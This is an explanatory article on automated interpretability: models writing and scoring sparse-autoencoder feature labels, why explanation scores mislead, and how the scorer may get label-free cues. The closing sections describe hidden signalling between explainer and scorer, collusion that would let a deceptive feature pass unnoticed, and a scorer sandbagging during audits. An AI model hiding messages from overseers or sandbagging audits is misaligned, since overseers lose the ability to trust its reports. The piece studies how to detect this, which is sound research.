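# Hidden signalling between the language models that write and score feature labels

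## Feature labels and how models write and score them

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of other language models respond to. One model reads texts on which a part is active and writes a short description of what they share. A second model uses that description to predict which other texts will activate the part, and the description's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Researchers adopted this method because current models have far more parts than people can inspect by hand. Since language models both write and read the descriptions, the wording could pass the second model information that a human reader would not find in it, which is called hidden signalling.

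### Splitting activations into features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use in their computations. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small model used in research. Researchers can study what these numbers represent by taking one neuron, a single unit of the network, at a time and looking for text that makes it active. This works well for some neurons, but most are polysemantic, which means they are active on several unrelated kinds of text and no short description fits them.

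*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis about why this happens, called superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a model may benefit from representing many more properties of text than that. It can fit them in if the directions overlap, and the overlap does little damage as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, the meaningful units are directions that span many neurons, and researchers have to search for them.

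A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for such directions. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, store its activations, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each stored list x from a few ingredients. The version that Cunningham and colleagues trained does this in two steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), then x̂ = Mᵀc

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each row of the matrix M is one direction, and the matching entry of c is the amount of that direction present in x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of c, weighted by a constant α, which drives most of them to zero. An entry of c, together with its direction, is a feature, which is active on some texts but inactive on most.

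One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations hurt the model's prediction of the "s" that follows an apostrophe, in words like "let's", more than any other prediction. Not every feature is this specific, and the method loses information, so a list of features doesn't describe everything a layer holds. Substituting the rebuilt activations for the real ones at one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

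A sparse autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which calls manual inspection infeasible. At five minutes per feature, inspecting 262,144 features would take one person about eleven working years. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026, first released in 2024). Inspecting 34 million features at the same pace would take about 1,400 working years.

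### Writing a label

A label is a short description of a feature, and the language model that writes it is called the explainer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of labelling at scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They built an open-source pipeline and ran it on autoencoders for the open-weight models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

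They began by recording where each feature was active over 10 million tokens of web text. In a Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active on the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature for which they had fewer than 20 usable fragments of text. A feature that responds only to something uncommon can therefore end up with no label, which matters if a reader is looking for that thing.

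For each remaining feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Delimiters marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and the activation strength followed each excerpt. The explainer was prompted to describe the common pattern concisely.

The choice of excerpts affects the label considerably. One Gemma feature is most active on the word "buffer" but also responds to "buff", "buffet" and the name Buffy. Given only the strongest excerpts, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given excerpts from the whole range of activity, it produced a label that also covered "buff" and Buffy, and accuracy on one of the tests described below rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The wider sample did better on average, but it can make a label worse. For a feature whose strongest excerpts were about food and leftovers, it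 led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

### Scoring it

The scorer is the language model that reads the label and predicts where the feature is active in texts the explainer has not seen. The explanation score measures how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. Of the several ways to compute it, three matter most here.

Simulation is the oldest scoring method. The scorer, called a simulator in this method, predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose a feature has the label "mentions of judges", and the test text is "The angry judge left court". The true activations on the five words are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists have a mean of 2, so the deviations from the mean are −2, −2, 6, −2, 0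 for the true activations and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. The products of the paired deviations add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the true activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

The simulator missed the weak activity on "court", but this barely lowered its score because the one strong token dominates the sum. If it had predicted 10 on "court" instead of "judge", the score would have been exactly 0. Predicting 5 rather than 10 on "judge" would have left the score at 0.97, since correlation ignores the overall scale. Real scores tend to be lower than this. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label that scored 0.55 was about the letter "W" and words that begin with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject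 or object".

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it can give high scores to labels that are too broad. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only the word "stop" is wrong about most sentences containing the word, yet a simulator that follows it can still reach a high correlation. EleutherAI proposed treating the label as a classifier that sorts texts by whether the feature is active or silent, and penalising it both for marking silent texts as active and for missing active ones.

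Detection tests a label on whole excerpts. The scorer sees the label and a shuffled handful of texts, some of which activate the feature, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Fuzzing tests the label on words. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones on which the feature is active. A label that names the right words but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 active and 100 silent excerpts, so guessing yields about 0.5. With their standard set-up, the median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

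| Score | What the scorer returns | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | a value for every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | yes or no for each excerpt | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | yes or no for each marked excerpt | $676 | 0.69 |

The figures are from Paulo and colleagues, and the costs are for scoring with Llama 70B. For the last column, people used a four-point scale to rate how well each of 81 labels fitted the text on which its feature was active. The ratings covered 700 excerpts.

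All of these scores concern the texts that make a feature active, but some features are easier to understand by what they cause the model to write next. Paulo and colleagues describe one that pushes Gemma towards words about reputation and has no simple description based on the preceding text. They devised a separate score for such effects and found that features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on it. A poor score can therefore mean that the explainer tried to describe a feature by its inputs when its effect on the output would have been easier to describe.

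### From GPT-2's neurons to public browsers

The loop of explainer and simulator predates its use on sparse autoencoders. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) built it at OpenAI for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model, showed GPT-4 the five on which a neuron was most active, and had it write a label. GPT-4 then used the label to simulate the neuron's activity on other text.

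OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and GPT-4's labels for randomly drawn neurons scored 0.12 on average. They also found that a simpler prompt, plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, improved GPT-3.5's labels but made little difference to GPT-4's.

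The neurons themselves were part of the problem. A few months later, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same scoring to sparse autoencoder features, which scored clearly higher than neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, at least in the early layers of a small model. The advantage had nearly vanished by the last layer. EleutherAI, and then Paulo and colleagues, worked on lowering the cost. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Academic groups can now pay for this themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes labelling and scoring 540 features for about $50, including $45 for the scoring.

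Many of the labels end up on Neuronpedia, a public website where people can look up a feature, see the texts that activate it most, and read its label. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site started in 2023 from OpenAI's data on GPT-2 and for a while ran as a game in which players wrote labels and a language model scored them. Players submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Machine-written labels still became the norm, and by March 2025 the site held more than 50 million labels. Paulo and colleagues released theirs there too.

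### Who reads the labels

At present, the people who use feature labels are mostly researchers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that use these features for purposes from retrieval and classification to regulating a model's behaviour. A label helps a researcher decide which feature to strengthen or suppress to steer a model, or which features to treat as part of the mechanism behind some output. Researchers can also use average label scores to judge an autoencoder, since a low average across all its features suggests that the autoencoder itself is poor.

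Such a decision could easily have gone wrong in one case from EleutherAI. The group labelled the features behind a classifier trained on short biographies, a standard test bed for gender bias. One feature was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The explainer at first found no other pattern, and anyone looking for gender bias would have passed over its label. It revised the label to mention female pronouns only after it was also shown the words the feature made more likely, with "her" and "she" at the top.

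The more ambitious use of labels is oversight. OpenAI said in 2023 that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment, but conceded that the techniques were a long way from surfacing dishonesty. Cunningham and colleagues name "enumerative safety" as a distant goal, meaning a complete list of a model's features, in terms people understand, that would guarantee the absence of behaviours such as deception. Under either plan, an overseer, whether a person or another model, would read labels to find features of concern. A person can't read 50 million labels but can search them. Neuronpedia, for example, lets users search by similarity to the label's text. If a feature involved in deception has a label about legal prose, a search for deception is unlikely to find it.

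The overseer therefore needs some reason to trust a label without repeating the work behind it. The explanation score provides a good one only if the scorer learns from a label what a person would. The human ratings collected by Paulo and colleagues lend this assumption some support, though 0.69 is far from perfect agreement and 81 labels is a small sample. EleutherAI itself cautioned that labels people find good might call for different scores. The explainer and the scorer are also often the same model, GPT-4 in the original work and Llama 70B in most of Paulo and colleagues' experiments. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses a Qwen and a Mistral model, each of which writes labels and tests the other's.

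The assumption can fail in several ways. A scorer may get less information from a label than a person would. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69 when an 8-billion-parameter scorer replaced the 70-billion-parameter one. A scorer may also do well without using the label, by exploiting regularities in the test data, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses. Or it may get more information than a person would, because the wording conveys something to a language model that it does not convey to people. The score then rises even though a person reading the label learns nothing more about the feature.

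## What a high explanation score does and does not show

An explanation score depends on the label, the language model that reads it, and the texts used to check the predictions. People tend to quote the score as a fact about the label alone, which can be misleading because the model and the texts can both change it considerably.

### One feature, several scores

A weaker scorer gives lower scores to the same labels, as Paulo and colleagues found when they tried a smaller model. The difference may be mostly one of scale, since EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes still correlate.

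The choice of texts is a bigger problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept Gemini Flash as the scorer and changed other parts of the procedure one at a time. Each experiment used about 250 features from autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the conditions change, and 0 means that a feature's score under one set of conditions doesn't help predict its score under another.

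| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of active examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each cell, the value for Pythia comes before the value for Apertus. Some of the low values are reasonable. A feature that responds to program code has little to respond to in Wikipedia, so its score should change with the body of text. The random draw has nothing to do with the feature and should not affect its score, but simulation scores from one draw did not predict those from the next. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance.

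Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual labels. Across four bodies of text, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A published average can therefore be reproducible even when the scores of individual labels are not, which matters to an overseer who looks up one feature and depends on its label. A low intraclass correlation can also arise when the sampled features differ little in quality, so the table doesn't prove that every individual score is noise.

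Small test sets probably explain part of the instability. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, an October 2026 preprint by Xupeng Chen, scored 105 published labels for 49 features, most of which had two labels. For between a quarter and a third of the features, depending on the test set, the better-scoring label differed between two halves of the same set. With ten texts per feature, that scorer could not reliably identify the better label.

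### Balanced accuracy

The mix of texts also matters. A fuzzing run stored on Neuronpedia typically has 20 active examples and 5 silent ones. A scorer that answers "yes" every time, without looking at anything, is right on 20 of the 25, or 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples answered "yes" + share of silent examples answered "no")

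A scorer that always answers "yes" gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Always answering "no" also gives 0.5, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 on average. EleutherAI used this measure because its sets were unbalanced, with 50 active and 20 silent examples.

Balanced accuracy is much worse at catching labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active on one excerpt in every 1,000, and its label fits that excerpt and one other. A scorer that follows the label gets every active excerpt right, and 998 of every 999 silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, although the feature is silent on half of the excerpts that fit the label. Testing on equal numbers of active and silent excerpts doesn't help much, because a random sample of 100 silent excerpts has only about a one in ten chance of including any that fit the label.

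Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scoring measures penalise descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They took a correct description of a unit, doubled the number of inputs it applied to by adding random ones, and recorded whether the score fell by more than 0.001. They also ran the opposite test, removing half of the inputs. Balanced accuracy almost always fell when the description became too narrow, but it fell for only 54% of units when the description became too broad. This problem was confined to units that are rarely active, as sparse autoencoder features are by design. For units active on more than a tenth of inputs, nearly all of the measures detected the extra inputs.

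Five of the 18 measures compared passed both tests. One is the F1 score, which combines the share of active texts that match the label with the share of matching texts that are active. In the example above, the F1 score would be 0.67, which is a clear warning. Plain correlation also passed, which is surprising given the reputation of simulation scoring.

### Why simulation rewards broad labels

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports an example from OpenAI's work on GPT-2 in which the label "stop" scores well even though its feature is active only after words like "don't".

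This happens because OpenAI tested on the texts where the neuron was most active and on a random sample of texts. In the most active texts, nearly every "stop" follows "don't" or a similar word, because texts without that pattern would not have been selected. The random texts seldom contain "stop". A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" therefore makes hardly any visible mistakes.

On ordinary text the broad label would make many wrong predictions. Suppose one "stop" in ten follows "don't", and the feature is either on or off. Over a large random sample, the correlation between the label's predictions and the feature's actual activations is then about √(1/10), or 0.32. On the selected texts, the same label scored with the same formula could get close to 1.

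Oikarinen and colleagues found that when a description was made too broad, correlation fell for 99.9% of units if the inputs were sampled randomly, but for only 60% if half of the inputs were among those that activated the unit most strongly. They also tested how well both versions separated right descriptions from wrong ones on units whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation on random inputs did best of all the measures, with an average precision of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the version with selected inputs.

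Random text would be the obvious remedy, but using it takes a lot of compute when a language model has to predict every token, because a rare feature needs a great deal of text before it appears. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also warns that the bias is worse for larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific.

### Rules that ignore the label

Even a label that is too broad contributes something to its score. In the October 2026 preprint, Chen asks how much of a score is available without a label. Chen defines a family of label-free rules that ignore the meaning of the text and use only how a test item is constructed: which tokens are in which positions, which tokens are marked, and which text each token belongs to.

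The main test used 1,001 of Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Nearly all the runs came from two scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Each active example is a 17-token excerpt cut around the point where the feature is most active, so the strongest token is the middle one, the ninth, in 91.3% of cases. The strongest token is almost always marked. A silent example has no strongest token, so the software marks tokens at random instead. But it restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the middle token.

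The rule "answer yes if the middle token has a mark" reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these runs. The language models given the label averaged 0.838, with Gemini at 0.864 and Llama at 0.812. A second rule, which counts the marks, reaches 0.969. It works because silent examples have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for the others.

Neuronpedia did not keep the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's current code, without knowing for certain which version had produced the runs. An error in the rebuilding would change where the marks fall in the silent examples. If they fell at random, the middle-token rule would get 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.16). The count rule's 0.969 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the marks fall.

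The preprint also gives an upper limit for every rule that uses only the marks. Write P₊ for the probabilities of the different patterns of marks on active examples, and P₋ for those on silent examples. The total variation distance between them, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences, taken over all patterns. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. The limit is:

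balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

This follows from the definition of balanced accuracy, which equals ½ × (1 + the share of "yes" on active examples − the share of "yes" on silent ones). A rule that uses only the marks can't make the difference between those shares larger than the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose that active examples have one mark 60% of the time and two marks 40% of the time, while silent examples have two marks 20% of the time and four marks 80% of the time. The absolute differences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, so the distance is half their sum, 0.8, and no rule based on the number of marks can exceed 0.9. Answering "yes" to one or two marks reaches 0.9, because it is right on every active example and on 80% of the silent ones.

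Chen derives a remedy from this limit, which is to draw the marks on silent examples from the same distribution as those on active ones. The distance would then be 0, and every rule based on marks alone would score 0.5 on average, so a scorer could do better only by using the label and the text. Chen has not built a test set this way.

### Did the scorers use the shortcut?

Judging from a small number of examples, the three scorers Chen checked probably don't use the middle-token shortcut, which is to accept an example if the mark is in the middle. Only examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer can test this, and each scorer had 16 of them. Eleven were active examples without a mark in the middle, and the scorers accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were silent examples with a mark in the middle, and the scorers rejected them all.

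The number of marks is harder to rule out as a signal. The scorers were more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have picked up on the number of marks, or those features may have been clearer cases.

A model trained on such data can score nearly as well without labels as with them. Chen trained a small scorer on the stored excerpts of 360 features. Its predictions for 100 other features had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activity. An identical model trained without any labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that. The full model made some use of its labels, since its score fell to 12% of its original value when Chen left the label blank, though its training data had included no blank labels. On natural text, the full model's correlation fell to 0.193. A high score on excerpts of this kind is therefore a poor guide to how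 well a trained scorer will do on other text.

The problem extends beyond one website. Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring software, always marks the same position in a silent example, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978 on items built with its code. On newer Neuronpedia runs for a Gemma model, the excerpts are longer and the strongest token can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule drops to 0.552. Counting marks still gives 0.981, against 0.794 for the scorers, although this rests on only 27 runs. Detection avoids the problem with marks because its examples are unmarked.

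A simulator can score at least as well as GPT-4 did on OpenAI's data by knowing which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them matter. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five most active texts before the others. Over 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, while GPT-4's simulations, made with the labels, reach 0.160. Chen thought of this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have exploited the order of the texts because it never saw it.

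### Natural text and shuffled labels

To see whether a scorer can succeed without such help, Chen built a cleaner test for 49 features. Each feature had about ten excerpts of 64 tokens from ordinary web text. Half contained an activation at a random position, and the rest were random excerpts. Always guessing the same position was no longer useful, because the best position for all features together gave a correlation of 0.015.

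The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The preprint declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, and Chen used the public interface. Jev rated each token on a ten-step scale for how well it fitted the label.

Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity. When Chen repeated the test with each feature's label replaced by another feature's (the shuffled-label baseline), the correlation fell to 0.013. The real label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within an excerpt, and only 0.045 from telling active excerpts from inactive ones. Jev's training data are secret, but the activations for this test had not been public before, so it can't have memorised them.

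Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so success on the cleaner test is not limited to one commercial product. However, when Chen tried two other open models of Jev's type on OpenAI's neurons, they did no better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

Jev had scored higher, 0.478, on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for the same features. Those excerpts are shorter and contain a larger share of active examples, so the position of the strongest token may not account for the whole difference. Jev's two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the stored excerpts put the features in the wrong order. However, the test was not very sensitive. On synthetic data, it detected a problem only when the position of the strongest token made up at least 60% of the mix that produced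 the scores.

### Accurate labels for networks that learned nothing

A score can also be high because the label is true, yet reveal little about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing and couldn't produce sensible text, but their features often received fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

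Heap and colleagues added a control in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random representation. Scores there fell to about chance, so the scorer was not simply accepting any label. The randomised networks, by contrast, still preserved information about which word they had received. Their features tended to be active on one token or a few, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers became less tied to particular tokens, but the scores barely reflected this change.

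Labels can also score well when parts of the autoencoder are largely untrained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions constrained to keep some components at or near their random starting values. In one comparison, the mean accuracy of the labels was 0.88 for the constrained version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

The labels may still be true, but their high scores are not enough to show that the features are the units the model computes with. A complete and accurate list of features for individual words would score very well but give an overseer little help in finding deception.

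### Do better scores go with more useful features?

If scores tracked something important about features, autoencoders with high scores should be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to a model's activations to push the output towards a concept. They trained 90 autoencoders for three models and measured the average detection score of each autoencoder's labels. A language model judged whether the steered output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

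The rankings of autoencoders by label score and by steering performance agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The autoencoder with the higher label score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The agreement was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 features active at once, and it disappeared for those with 520 or more.

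Wang and colleagues then picked out the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. Steering with these features worked considerably better. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale that goes up to 2. The size of the improvement was unrelated to the label scores, with a tau of −0.07. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best.

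That last conclusion goes a little too far. The study measured improvement as a percentage of each autoencoder's own starting score, so an autoencoder that started low had more room to gain. Since those with high label scores tended to start higher, this alone could push the relationship towards zero or below it. The study also compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a well-scored label marks a useful feature within one of them. Steering depends on a feature's effect on the output, while these scores concern the texts that activate it. The weak link of 0.30 is better supported, and it is enough to show that a high average score is a poor guide to usefulness for steering.

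### What a score has to beat

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes a standard for a score to count as evidence about a label. The scorer must do better than the best label-free rule on the same items, and swapping in another feature's label must bring its score down to that rule's level or below. The preprint's own results show how differently the same kind of number can fare:

| Test items | Scorer | Real label | Best label-free rule | Shuffled label |
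| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs | Gemini and Llama 70B | 0.838 | 0.979 | not given |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-4 | 0.160 | 0.227 | not given |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.227 | 0.017 |
| Natural text | Jev | 0.331 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Natural text | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The Neuronpedia figures are balanced accuracies, and the rest are correlations. The highest score with real labels, 0.838, does not meet the standard, while Jev's 0.331 on natural text does. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.194 is far above the label-free rule's 0.015, but the model fails the second condition because its score with shuffled labels, 0.019, is also slightly above the rule's.

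Scores need to be compared with both shuffled-label and no-label baselines. Jev's result on OpenAI's neurons collapses with shuffled labels, so the labels do affect its predictions. But a rule that uses no label does better, so a correlation of 0.197 is little evidence of how good the labels are. The shuffled-label baseline can also make a test seem to depend on the labels more than it does. Chen's small trained scorer kept only 31% of its score with shuffled labels, which suggests that most of the score came from the labels, but the copy trained without labels reached 83%. Presumably, a wrong label misleads the scorer, so it misses answers it could have inferred from how the items were constructed.

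Given what van der Ben and colleagues found, the margin over both comparisons should also hold on a new sample of texts. A label that is too broad can still pass, since "stop" describes the "don't stop" feature far better than a random label does. A label that relies on hidden signalling can also pass, because shuffling removes everything the label conveys to the scorer, both what a person would understand from it and anything else in the wording. The score drops by the same amount whichever of the two the scorer was using.

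## Hidden signalling, collusion and ordinary error

There is a simple argument that scoring should keep labels accurate. Scorers take labels at face value, so a false label misleads them and scores badly. An explainer trained to get high scores will therefore learn not to write false labels.

Suppose a feature that tracks deception is labelled "legal prose". If 2% of the active excerpts and 2% of the silent ones are legal prose, a scorer that follows the label answers "yes" only to those. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.02 + 0.98) = 0.5, the same as guessing, so anyone who sees the score knows to ignore the label.

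### Where the deterrence argument fails

The argument describes deterrence only if scores affect what the explainer writes. In most labelling pipelines the explainer never receives its scores, which are used only to filter labels afterwards. Scores have more influence when someone trains the explainer on them or keeps the best-scoring of several labels. In 2023 OpenAI used a milder version of this, raising scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to a label and then revise it. These methods favour whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the label more accurate.

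A false label need not mislead the scorer when the test items give away the answers, as some stored data do through cues that work without the label. Better test items can fix this fault in the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, swapping the labels on natural text removed nearly all of the scorer's success, so a false label would have lowered the score there. Van der Ben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which misleading descriptions scored well without any cooperation between models.

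Better test items don't help if the scorer doesn't read the label in its ordinary sense. The explainer and scorer could share an understanding of the wording that other readers lack, so a label that is false in its ordinary sense could still lead to correct predictions. Standard practice allows this. In the widely used SAEBench score, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a single model writes the description and then uses it to predict which new texts activate the feature.

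*DECODE* uses Llama 3.1 70B both as the scorer and as one of three explainers, and acknowledges that a model may be biased towards its own output. It argues that the yes-or-no format reduces this bias because the scorer never rates a label's quality. That is a reasonable argument about bias, but a model can also answer yes-or-no questions correctly because it interprets its own phrasing unusually well. Comparing the scores of Llama's labels with those of the other two explainers, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wouldn't show whether this happened, because those models worked from different inputs.

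### Hidden signalling as a gap between readers

A label's overt meaning is what a competent reader learns from it without any private agreement with the writer. Hidden signalling means the label gives the scorer information beyond its overt meaning. To detect it, someone has to compare how much the scorer and an outside reader each learn from the same label.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure the difference. Steganography is hiding a message in something that looks innocent. The traditional test for it is whether a text differs statistically from ordinary text of the same kind. This test requires a sample known to contain no hidden messages, which is hard to get when models write all the text, and it fails against methods that leave the statistics unchanged. Anwar and colleagues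 instead compare the decisions that readers make after seeing the text.

Applied to labels, their measure starts with the usable information that a reader gets from a label:

I(reader) = U(reader, with the label) − U(reader, without the label)

Here U is the best average result the reader can achieve on a chosen task, such as balanced accuracy in predicting where the feature is active. The gap is then:

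gap = I(scorer) − I(outside reader)

A positive gap means the label contains something the scorer can use and the outside reader can't. Suppose both readers get 0.50 without the label, and with it the scorer gets 0.80 and the outside reader 0.60. The label raises the scorer's result by 0.30 and the outside reader's by 0.10, so the gap is 0.20. Two-thirds of the scorer's gain (0.20/0.30) was therefore unavailable to the outside reader.

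Subtracting the score each reader gets without the label avoids counting cues in the test items as hidden signalling. If both readers reach 0.75 from the test items alone, a scorer that reaches 0.80 with the label has gained only 0.05 from it. These cues can still make a real gap between the readers look smaller, because they leave less room for the label to raise scores.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on signals they had built themselves, because they judged that current models were only beginning to develop the ability to signal this way. When the same trained model served as both readers, the gap was about zero. When the outside reader lacked the relevant training, up to 92% of the usable information was inaccessible to it.

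They also trained a model to write summaries of loan applications whose tone revealed the right decision. Any capable model could read this code, so an untrained copy predicted the decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model, and there was no positive gap.

The gap depends on the task as well as on the readers. In one experiment, an altered text showed almost no gap when readers had to work out the answer to a problem, but a large one when they had to notice remarks about being under evaluation. A scorer predicts a feature's activity, while an overseer wants to know whether the feature is a cause for concern. A label could be good enough for the scorer's task but not for the overseer's, so it makes sense to measure both.

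Nobody can observe the best result a reader could achieve, so researchers estimate it by prompting a model. If they underestimate the outside reader, they get a false alarm, and if they underestimate the scorer, they miss a real signal. A scorer might also do badly on purpose during an audit, which researchers call sandbagging. This is less of a problem for labels than for most evaluations, because a scorer that underperforms also lowers the explanation score. To sandbag successfully, it would have to distinguish the audit from ordinary scoring.

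### Four labels that look suspicious

The definition should separate hidden signalling from the more ordinary ways labels go wrong. The table applies it to four labels that go wrong in these ways and to one with a hidden signal. The scores are invented balanced accuracies, and both readers are assumed to score 0.50 without a label.

| Label | Scorer | Outside reader | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
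| True but too broad | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Technical shorthand, read by a layperson | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Technical shorthand, read by a specialist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| True but omits what matters | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| False, with a hidden signal | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The label "stop" is too broad for the "don't stop" feature and can still score well, but a person who reads it makes the same predictions as the scorer. A wrong label misleads the person and the scorer equally, and the error can be detected from its low score.

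Technical shorthand is a harder case. A layperson learns little from the label "CSRF tokens", while a web developer recognises it as the name for codes that websites use to check that a request is genuine. If the outside reader is a layperson, the gap is as large as it is for the real hidden signal in the last row. The gap disappears if the outside reader is a web developer, who is the kind of competent reader the definition refers to.

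Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can't show whether a writer hid something on purpose or the outside reader was less capable. They recommend measuring it with several readers of increasing ability, since a gap that persists with strong readers is better evidence of steganography. For labels, the readers should also differ in what they know, because even a very capable reader may not know a specialist's abbreviations.

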